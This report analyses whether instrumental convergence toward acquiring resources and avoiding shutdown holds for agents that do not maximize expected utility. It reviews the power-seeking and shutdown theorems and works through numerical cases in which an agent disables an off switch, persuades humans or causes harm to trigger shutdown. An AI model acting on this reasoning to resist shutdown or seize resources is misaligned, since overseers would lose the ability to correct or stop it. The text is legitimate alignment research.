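# Instrumental convergence without expected utility: ambiguity aversion, risk sensitivity and incomplete preferences

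## The argument for instrumental convergence and the agents it is tested on

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals (things an agent values for their own sake) give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. The claim matters in the study of risk from artificial intelligence (AI) because it would let people predict some of a capable system's behaviour without knowing its final goals. For example, a machine built to play chess and a machine built to make paperclips could both use more computing power, and both would achieve little once switched off.

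The usual arguments for instrumental convergence concern agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of an option, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and takes the option with the highest total. Decision theorists have described many agents that choose differently. Some give extra weight to the worst outcomes, some hold no single probability for an event, and some have pairs of options that they do not rank. Whether these agents would also gather resources and resist shutdown is a separate question, and answering it requires examining the original arguments step by step.

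### The argument in Omohundro and Bostrom

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include tendencies to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Later writers usually date the paper to 2008, because it appeared in conference proceedings that February.

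The argument has two stages, which are clearest in the ten-minute conference talk by Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*. He starts with what a self-improving system would become. He argues from the expected utility theorem of economics that an agent that does not behave as if it maximized expected utility can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own standards. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Markets and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. Omohundro thinks that a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for all its weaknesses and remove them if that did not take too many resources, so that in the limit it would behave as a rational economic agent.

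*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) then derives the drives for a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a future in which someone unplugs it has very low utility, and a robot that maximizes expected utility will have the subgoal of preventing that future. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has reason to stop the roboticist permanently, even by murder, which its utility function doesn't penalize. Omohundro gives a separate argument for the pursuit of resources. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks.

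In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis in the form that most people now discuss. He argued that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His case for self-preservation is more guarded than Omohundro's. If an agent's final goal reaches some way into the future, there are many scenarios in which the agent could help achieve it if it still exists, so under a fairly wide range of conditions it will care to some degree about its own survival.

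Bostrom makes a stronger claim about resources. He argues that mature technology could turn matter and energy to nearly any purpose, and that self-replicating space probes would make distant resources so easy to reach that collecting them could be worthwhile even under steeply declining returns. In a footnote, he considers an expected utility maximizer whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, and would continue as long as no alternative had a higher expected utility.

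Bostrom's argument does not depend on the prediction that AI systems will become expected utility maximizers, and he has doubts about one argument for that prediction. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Bostrom replies that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, may lose little by having some incoherent beliefs. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, makes a similar objection to the first stage of Omohundro's argument. It grants that agents who depart from expected utility are exploitable, but denies that this directly implies that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer.

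Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical that optimization weeds out every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility, though he assumes an expected utility maximizer in his own formal treatment. He says this assumption restricts the agent's instrumental rationality, which is how it gets from its goals to its choices. It leaves the final goals open, because an expected utility maximizer can have any ranking of final outcomes. Omohundro and Bostrom vary the agent's goals and ask what stays the same, and one can ask the same question while varying the decision rule.

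The thesis has critics even with the rule held fixed. Tarsney reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts some convergent instrumental goals but does not count power among them, and that David Thorstad finds little support for fears of catastrophe in others' formal arguments. Tarsney himself thinks the claim about power has some truth but is of limited use for prediction, because without information about an agent's final goals, we often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power. He also separates this claim from the larger argument that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous, which needs further premises, such as the premise that developers will struggle to remove an unwanted tendency before they deploy a system.

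### Two conclusions with different premises

Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown usually appear together, and both are plausibly forms of power-seeking, but the arguments for them depend on different conditions. The argument for acquiring resources depends on the agent having a goal that more resources would serve better. If a modest stock already satisfies the goal, the agent has at most the weak, residual reason to acquire more that is described in the paperclip footnote. The argument for avoiding shutdown depends on the agent's own continued operation mattering for its goal. Bostrom observes that for software that can copy itself, the survival of one implementation need not be an important instrumental value, provided that something with the same goals carries on.

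So an agent can have a reason to avoid being shut down without having much reason to acquire resources, or the reverse. A chess robot playing its last game has a reason to stay on until the game ends but little reason to steal money. An agent that has handed its project to a trusted successor may want more resources for the project but lose nothing if someone switches it off. Later theorems, including Elliott Thornley's on shutdown, state premises of this kind precisely.

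Both arguments also move from the claim that some means would be useful to the claim that the agent will pursue it. This step needs no theory of risk when the means has no drawbacks and is certain to work, as when the chess robot is offered extra computing power unconditionally. Seizing resources from someone else, or disabling an off switch while people are watching, is likely to require some sacrifice and may fail. Bostrom allows for this in part. He writes that agents without the technology to expand using few resources may often find it not worth investing what they have in getting more, and that the same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power. Whether an attempt is worth making then depends on how the agent weighs a chance of gain against a chance of loss. Expected utility provides the rule for that weighing, so replacing it could change the conclusion.

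### Expected utility and its four axioms

Suppose a lottery L leads to outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u is the agent's utility function. The utilities need not measure pleasure, money or anything else that one could read off the outcomes beforehand. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to extract them from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, and look for the lottery between those two cities that the person finds exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If it is the lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. One may choose a different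 zero and a different unit, as with temperature scales, but the relative distances between the cities stay the same.

The method works only if the preferences have enough structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that one can represent an agent's preferences over lotteries as maximizing expected utility if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
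- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A. Omohundro's circling traveller violates this axiom.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. If the agent prefers L₁ to L₂, it also prefers a lottery that gives L₁ with probability p and L₃ otherwise to one that gives L₂ with probability p and L₃ otherwise, for any L₃ and any p above zero.

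Some of the axioms are more secure than others. Many people reject continuity when they imagine risking their life for $10, although they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Completeness looks doubtful when the options differ in kind, as in the encyclopedia's example of making two more people literate or letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers think a rational agent can leave some such pairs unranked, but most decision theorists still hold that the agent should be able to fill in its missing preferences without violating the other requirements of rationality. Independence seems compelling in the abstract, but people regularly violate it in practice.

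In von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, each lottery specifies the probabilities of its outcomes. Leonard Savage extended the theory in 1954 to agents who must form their own probabilities. In his version, an option is an act, which assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Preferences over acts that obey Savage's axioms determine a utility function and a single probability function. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, which requires that a preference between two acts not depend on what happens in states where both acts have the same outcome.

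### Agents that give up part of the theory

An agent can depart from expected utility in its utilities, its probabilities, or how it combines them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sorts the rival theories the same way. Four kinds of agent matter for instrumental convergence.

- A rank-dependent agent drops independence, because the weight it gives an outcome depends on the outcome's rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability.
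- A maxmin expected utility agent drops the single probability function, and the sure-thing principle along with it, and ranks an option by its lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities.
- An agent with imprecise probabilities and no such rule for condensing them into one number drops completeness as well as the single probability function, since it prefers one option to another only when every probability function in its set favours that option.
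- An agent with incomplete preferences over outcomes drops completeness even when it knows all the probabilities.

Incompleteness is easy to confuse with indifference. Suppose someone has no preference between a career in the military and a career as a priest. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher military salary would make them prefer the military. Many people would still have no preference. They have a preference gap, which is a lack of preference that persists when one of the options gets slightly better or worse.

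### Two ways to be averse to risk

One form of risk aversion is compatible with all four axioms, and another is not. In an example adapted from the encyclopedia's survey of rival theories, two coffee drinkers both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between no cups and two. The first cannot tolerate more than one cup, so zero, one and two cups have utilities of 0, 1 and 1. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5, against 1 for the certain cup, so the preference follows from expected utility maximization. The second drinker values each cup equally, so the utilities are 0, 1 and 2, and both options have an expected utility of 1. An expected utility maximizer would be indifferent, but this drinker still prefers the certain cup because a guaranteed minimum matters more to her than a possible gain above it.

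The first drinker has a curved utility function, so each additional unit adds less utility than the last. An agent can value resources in the same way, and it may then turn down gambles that offer more resources on average while still obeying every axiom. Any theorem that holds for all expected utility maximizers therefore applies to it. The second drinker fits Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a rank-dependent theory. With two possible outcomes, the agent takes the utility of the worse one and adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of the improvement and the function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², the coin flip is worth 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so she takes the certain cup.

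From that one choice an observer could not tell the two drinkers apart, since a curved utility function would fit them both. A pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 does separate curvature from rank-dependence. Choose first between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. Then choose between a 0.11 chance of $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise in both cases. Most people take the certain million in the first choice and go for the $5 million in the second. For an expected utility maximizer the first preference requires

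0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0)

and the second requires the opposite inequality. No utility function satisfies both, however one bends it. A rank-dependent rule that gives less than proportional weight to improvements with a small chance can accommodate the pair.

Curvature in the utility function also explains caution about small stakes poorly. Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximizer that would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum. It is hard to believe that a mildly cautious person would do this, which gives some reason to think that curvature does not account for all ordinary risk aversion.

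Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe expected utility maximization as requiring strict risk neutrality. This is correct for payoffs already measured in utility. A coin flip between winning 10 and losing 1 has the same expected utility, 4.5, as a coin flip between winning 1,000,010 and losing 1,000,001, so the theory treats them as equally good. The description is too strong for payoffs in money or resources, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Their practical concern is that people are rarely expected utility maximizers and are most often risk-averse, and developers will have to decide whether an AI agent should copy its user's attitude to risk or have one set by the developers.

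### The gamble case and the protection case

Two numerical decision problems allow a direct comparison between all these agents. The numbers are stipulated and do not estimate any real system's prospects. Payoffs measure the resources the agent ends up with and can use to pursue its goal, whatever that is.

In the gamble case, the agent has 40 units and can either keep them or try to seize more. It ends with 100 units if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The chance of success is 0.5. For an agent that has a set of probabilities instead of a single one, the chance ranges from 0.3 to 0.7.

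In the protection case, humans control an off switch. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it ends with 100 if the humans do not shut it down and 0 if they do. The chance of shutdown is 0.35, with a range from 0.1 to 0.6. The agent can instead disable the switch, which takes 40 of the 100 and leaves it with 60 for certain.

| Case | Option | Final resources | Expected resources | Expected resources across the range |
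|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Keep what it has | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Gamble | Try to seize more | 100 or 0 | 50 | 30 to 70 |
| Protection | Leave the switch alone | 100 or 0 | 65 | 40 to 90 |
| Protection | Disable the switch | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The natural baseline is a risk-neutral expected utility maximizer, whose utility equals its resources, u(w) = w. In the gamble case, it tries to seize more because the expected value of trying is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is more than the 40 units it already has. In the protection case, it leaves the switch alone because the expected value of doing so is 0.65 × 100 = 65, which is more than the 60 units it would have after disabling the switch. It would keep its 40 units if the chance of success were below 0.4, and it would disable the switch if the chance of shutdown were above 0.4. The probability ranges in both cases include values above and below 0.4.

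Even the baseline agent acts on only one of the two conclusions that Omohundro and Bostrom drew, because disabling the switch uses too many resources. If disabling it used none, the risk-neutral agent would choose a certain 100 units over an expected 65 and disable the switch, much as Omohundro's chess robot does. At these odds the agent would give up at most 35 units to disable the switch, but doing so takes 40. Both of the agent's choices also depend on utility being linear in resources, which none of the four axioms of expected utility requires.

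Seizing resources is the risky option in the gamble case, while disabling the switch is the safe option in the protection case. This contrast would be less clear-cut in practice, because the cases assume that disabling the switch always works, that the humans do not retaliate, and that a shutdown wipes out everything the agent could have achieved. The last assumption would not hold for an agent with copies or a successor. Each of the other agents will face the same two choices with the same numbers.

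## Theorems on power-seeking without expected utility

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence mainly from examples. Several later papers try to prove it, usually by counting goals. More ways of valuing a fixed list of outcomes favour keeping options open than favour closing them off. This argument might not require the agent to maximize expected utility, since it depends largely on how many outcomes each action leaves available.

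### Counting reward functions

The best-known count is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and the effects of an action depend only on the current state. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards. An agent that follows one therefore maximizes expected utility, with reward as the utility.

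They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy starting at s, R(s) is the reward for being at s, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

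These numbers depend on the distribution. If only the shutdown state ever carries a reward, for example, it has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare actions by counting reward functions in a way that works for any distribution. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that assign the same numbers to the states in any order. One action "tends to" be optimal compared with another if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the first as favour the second. They prove that, under some conditions on which states the agent can reach, this holds when the options that follow the first action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow the second. They also prove that agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular state that leads only back to itself. Models often represent shutdown as such a state,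 so these agents tend to avoid it.

The result isn't true by definition, because gaining power can be a detour. In an example from Turner and colleagues' appendix, going north leads to a position of power 3/4 and going north-east to one of power 2/3, but north-east is twice as likely to be optimal. They also state two limits. Their count gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although designers try to choose good reward functions, and the result concerns optimal policies, which trained systems rarely reach on complex tasks.

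### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They found that the counting argument needs retargetability instead, which means that relabelling the valued outcomes must relabel the agent's choices in the same way.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can stop, which leads to outcome S, or continue, which lets it choose among outcomes X, Y and Z. The four outcomes have utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, so there are 24 possible orderings. An agent that takes the best outcome stops in the 6 orderings where S has a utility of 4. Swapping the utility of S with that of X, Y or Z in any of these produces an ordering in which the agent continues. No two swaps produce the same ordering, because X is best after one, Y after another and Z after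 the third. So the agent continues in at least 3 × 6 = 18 orderings.

The general theorem has the same structure. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. Suppose that whenever a decision rule favours A, n permutations of its goals make it favour B. Suppose also that the permuted goals are all distinct and that the agent could have any of them. Then in every orbit, the rule favours B for at least n times as many goals as it favours A.

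Turner and Tadepalli prove that many rules meet these conditions. An agent that minimizes utility also continues in 18 of the 24 orderings, because it usually has to continue to reach the worst outcome. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3 favours continuing in 12 orderings and is evenly split in the other 12. A rule that always stops, whatever the utilities, is not retargetable. Their broadest theorem covers any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, even if the rule does not maximize expected utility. It therefore leaves out rank-dependent agents, maxmin agents and agents with incomplete preferences.

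They also apply the idea to training, where they permute the reward function. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so changing the reward can't redirect it to treasure elsewhere, though it can redirect an algorithm that explores well. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will produce agents that tend to seek power for most reward functions.

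### Rank-dependent and maxmin agents

The paper has no theorem for rank-dependent or maxmin rules, but its counting argument extends to both. The extensions below and their numbers are derived in this report.

When an option has more than two possible outcomes, with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, a rank-dependent agent values it at

V = u₁ + r(q₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(qₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where qᵢ is the chance of getting uᵢ or better. Its retargetability follows in four steps:

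1. Swap two outcomes everywhere, both in the utility function and in the lotteries that make up the options.
2. Each utility now belongs to a different outcome but has the same probability as before.
3. The ranks depend only on the utilities, so every qᵢ is the same and so is V. The function r stays fixed, since it applies to probabilities and not to particular outcomes.
4. If the swap turns the menu of options into itself, then swapping the utilities alone moves the agent's choice from one option to its counterpart.

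The last step requires a symmetrical menu. Suppose the agent gets whichever of the four outcomes it chooses with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails, with utility 0. A rank-dependent agent with r(p) = p² still continues in 18 of the 24 orderings. Now suppose stopping leads to S for certain and only continuing carries the 0.2 chance of failure. If S has utility 3, an expected utility maximizer values the best alternative at 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and continues, while the rank-dependent agent values it at 0.64 × 4 = 2.56 and stops. The rank-dependent agent now continues in only 12 of the 24 orderings, which is not a majority.

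Relabelling the outcomes in both a maxmin agent's utilities and every probability function in its set does not change an option's lowest expected utility, so the rule is retargetable if both change together. Permuting the utilities alone is enough only when the agent is equally uncertain about all the outcomes. Suppose S is available with a known probability of 0.5, while X, Y and Z are each available with a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The maxmin agent compares 0.5 × u(S) with 0.2 times the highest of the other three utilities. It continues only if S has the lowest utility of the four, which happens in 6 of the 24 orderings.

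| Agent | All options have the same known risk | Only continuing is risky (0.8) | Stopping has known odds, continuing unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | 18 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Maxmin | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

In the last column, the first two agents treat the unknown odds as 0.5. Permuting the set of probabilities together with the utilities would restore the 18 for the maxmin agent, but the count would then cover combinations of goals and evidence. Someone predicting a particular agent needs to know what most goals would favour given the evidence that agent has. Ambiguity aversion can reverse the majority if an agent knows more about what happens after it stops than about what happens if it continues.

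The theorem implies nothing about the gamble case or the protection case, because in both, one option is certain and the other is a lottery, and no relabelling of outcomes turns a certain outcome into a lottery.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The counting argument also works for an agent with incomplete preferences that picks at random among its undominated options, meaning those to which it prefers no available alternative. Such an agent has no single utility function to permute, so we permute its whole pattern of preferences, including the gaps. If S was undominated before S and X swap places, X is undominated afterwards and is chosen with the probability S had before. For example, an agent that prefers S to everything else and has no preferences among X, Y and Z will stop. Of the four versions of this pattern, one for each possible favourite, three lead the agent to continue.

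This extension, also derived here, proves less than it seems to. An agent with no preferences continues three times out of four because continuing leads to three of the four outcomes. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents have reason to do, and this agent has no reason to continue. Retargetability alone therefore can't show whether an agent values a state as a means or just often ends up there.

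A preference gap can also remove the tendency altogether if it is tied to one feature of the outcomes. Suppose that S is a short trajectory, that X, Y and Z are long ones of equal length, and that the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. (This condition is Elliott Thornley's POST, which a later section covers.) Swapping S with X would give the agent preferences between a short trajectory and a long one. The condition forbids such preferences, so the theorem's requirement fails. The only permutations left are the 6 that rearrange X, Y and Z among themselves. Under each of them, S and the best of the three long trajectories are both undominated, so an agent that picks at random between those two stops half the time.

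### Power as a set of available lotteries

Tarsney measures power differently, as the set of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about from its position in a decision tree. His agent maximizes expected utility and has a randomly generated utility function. He assumes only that the process generating this function favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function, and almost never produces an agent that values all outcomes equally.

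He proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might after a gain in money or computing power, the agent is practically certain to choose the first position, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

The first proof relies on expected utility being linear in probabilities, so it does not carry over to rank-dependent agents as it stands. The second takes the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. A rank-dependent agent whose function r always increases also likes that change, so the stronger result extends to it, as long as it will later choose the lottery it now likes best. (An agent that expects to choose differently later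 can prefer a smaller menu.) This extension is not in Tarsney's paper. A maxmin agent behaves like any expected utility maximizer in his trees, because all the probabilities in them are known.

Real sets of options rarely contain one another in this way. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His counterexample has four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants exactly one outcome gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose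 therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common.

The claim becomes more predictive when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict a great deal about an AI with a good chance of gaining such power, and relatively little about one in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options. This conclusion depends less on expected utility than the others do. Any agent with complete preferences that likes getting its best outcome for certain at least as much as any lottery will rank absolute power at the top. A maxmin agent would value near-absolute power as highly only if success were nearly certain under every probability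 function in its set.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also asks what an agent with random desires would do, and finds weaker tendencies. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes them as tendencies to preserve options, preserve the agent's current goals, and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow doubts that disempowering humans would preserve options, since the agent would then have fewer others to interact with. He also points out that one can define power so that it is trivially useful, for example as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up.

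The tendency to leave less to chance, at least, depends on the decision rule. Suppose an agent chooses between two certain outcomes and a coin flip over two others, and all four utilities are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. An expected utility maximizer chooses the coin flip with probability 7/24, slightly less than the 1/3 that would result from picking among the three options at random. An agent that judges a lottery by its worst outcome chooses it with probability 1/6, and one that judges a lottery by its best outcome chooses it with probability 1/2. So the bias against the coin flip grows with extreme caution and reverses with extreme optimism.

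One can object that Gallow's models leave out ways for an agent to improve its later position. For example, more computing power may not let an agent attempt anything new but may raise its chance of succeeding at anything it attempts. Tarsney's result about sets that extend in every direction covers such improvements, so I think it is the better guide to resources, though it assumes that the improvement helps with every goal.

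### Whether the counts support an argument about catastrophe

According to Thorstad, arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe require agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money serves many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Turner and colleagues prove results about options and shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

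Thorstad also objects to the counting of states itself. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The same theorems then imply that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. In the example above, if stopping led to a choice among six outcomes instead of one, the best of the nine outcomes would lie on that side in two-thirds of the orderings. Counting states is a poor guide to a sophisticated agent's behaviour if the agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, and if it would not, designers have an easy way to make it harmless. The objection applies equally to the results for rank-dependent, maxmin and randomly choosing agents, which use the same count.

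Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published a theorem in 2023 about trained agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes their model, in which an agent maximizes expected discounted reward and has learned a reward function that produces optimal behaviour in every state it visited during training. The agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down or go on to other unfamiliar states. For any learned reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning produces another function that fits the training equally well. If the agent discounts the future little enough, this second function makes shutdown suboptimal. If the two functions are also equally likely, then the more states there are to which the agent can keep returning, the less likely it is to shut down.

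Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one and could do many other things with it. Current AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An agent could likewise learn that it should honour shutdown requests.

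The best reply is that the argument does not need exact equality. If each reward function that favours shutdown has n distinct counterparts that oppose it, the opposing functions remain more likely overall unless training makes some of the shutdown-favouring ones more than n times as likely as their counterparts. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be worrying. The dispute then depends on how strongly training favours compliance in unfamiliar situations, which permuting rewards cannot settle. Thorstad finds it reasonable to worry that current training gives systems little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and to propose including more of both.

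## Theorems on shutdown avoidance, condition by condition

The theorems in the previous section are based on counting goals. Other theorems concern a single agent, whatever its goal, and show how general conditions on its preferences determine what it will do about an off switch. One can check these conditions separately for each kind of agent. However, some shutdown avoidance follows from a principle so weak that nearly every decision rule satisfies it.

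### When preventing shutdown is free

In a variant of the protection case, disabling the switch uses no resources. If the humans would have left the agent running, it ends with 100 units whether or not it disables the switch. If they would have shut it down, it ends with 100 units if it disables the switch and 0 if it doesn't. Disabling the switch is never worse and sometimes better, so it dominates leaving the switch alone.

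All the agents introduced so far respect dominance. A dominating option has at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of utility, so a rank-dependent agent can't value it less than the option it dominates. It also has at least as high an expected utility under every probability function in a maxmin agent's set, so its lowest expected utility is at least as high.

The maxmin agent may only weakly prefer to disable the switch. Suppose it has two probability functions. Under the first, the project will yield 10 units and the humans will leave the switch alone. Under the second, the project will yield 100 units unless the agent is shut down, which has probability 0.35. The agent's worst-case expectation is 10 units whether or not it disables the switch, so it is indifferent. A rank-dependent agent whose function r is strictly increasing strictly prefers to disable the switch whenever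 a shutdown is possible and would make it worse off.

The argument assumes that continuing is at least as good for the agent as shutdown in every state. It doesn't apply to an agent whose project might end worse than a shutdown, or to one that has no preference about how long it runs. The agent's choice must also not affect which state occurs. Thorstad illustrates why this matters with a flawed argument against paying taxes, that you are better off keeping the money whether or not you go to jail. This ignores that keeping the money makes jail more likely. For an off switch, the right states describe what the humans would do if the agent left it alone.

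An attempt to prevent shutdown that requires no sacrifice still dominates doing nothing, even if it might fail, as long as failure leaves the agent no worse off. Attitudes to risk and ambiguity start to matter when prevention requires a sacrifice or could backfire. Suppose the agent values survival at 100 and shutdown at 0, and the chance of shutdown is known to be 0.35 if it does nothing. If it tries to persuade the humans not to shut it down, which requires no sacrifice, the chance lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6. A maxmin agent values doing nothing at 65 and the attempt at 40, its worst case, so it does nothing. An expected utility maximizer that puts the chance of shutdown after the attempt at 0.3 values the attempt at 70, so it makes the attempt.

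### Paying to prevent or cause a shutdown

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved the first results about costly prevention, which apply to expected utility maximizers. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It gets the utility of its ordinary task if they don't press the button, and a fixed utility c for shutting down if they do. The agent will sacrifice some task utility to make pressing less likely if c is low enough, and to make it more likely if c is high enough.

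In the protection case, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.65 × 100 + 0.35c and disabling it is worth 60, so the agent disables it only if c is below about −14. If disabling took 10 units instead of 40, the threshold would be about 71, and if it took none, the threshold would be 100. If c is above 100, the agent would rather the humans shut it down. The fewer units manipulation takes, the closer designers must set c to the value of carrying on.

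An agent that wants to shut down but can't reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that someone presses it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, think this problem is not so serious. They propose building agents that want to shut down, because one that escaped human control would shut itself down.

Soares and colleagues also examined utility indifference, which adjusts the utility of shutdown so that it always equals what the agent expects if the button stays unpressed. The agent then won't give up any utility just to change the chance of pressing, but it acts as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and it can build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10 and just watching the coin at 5. It also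 won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues suggest that a solution may have to abandon utility maximization, but they had no replacement.

### Thornley's first theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. In the first, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent humans from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. These actions change the probability of pressing and nothing else about what follows. The theorem has six conditions:

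- Menu-independence: the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Transitivity, as in the axioms of expected utility.
- Monotonicity: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
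- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its present actions.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and to cause pressing if it prefers what follows when the humans press it. In the proof, the last condition ensures that interference doesn't matter in itself, so the three actions are mixtures of the same two prospects in different proportions. Monotonicity then implies that the agent prefers the action with the largest share of its preferred prospect.

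The theorem requires neither completeness nor the full independence axiom. It also doesn't imply that the agent has any preference about the button.

### Completeness, patience and price

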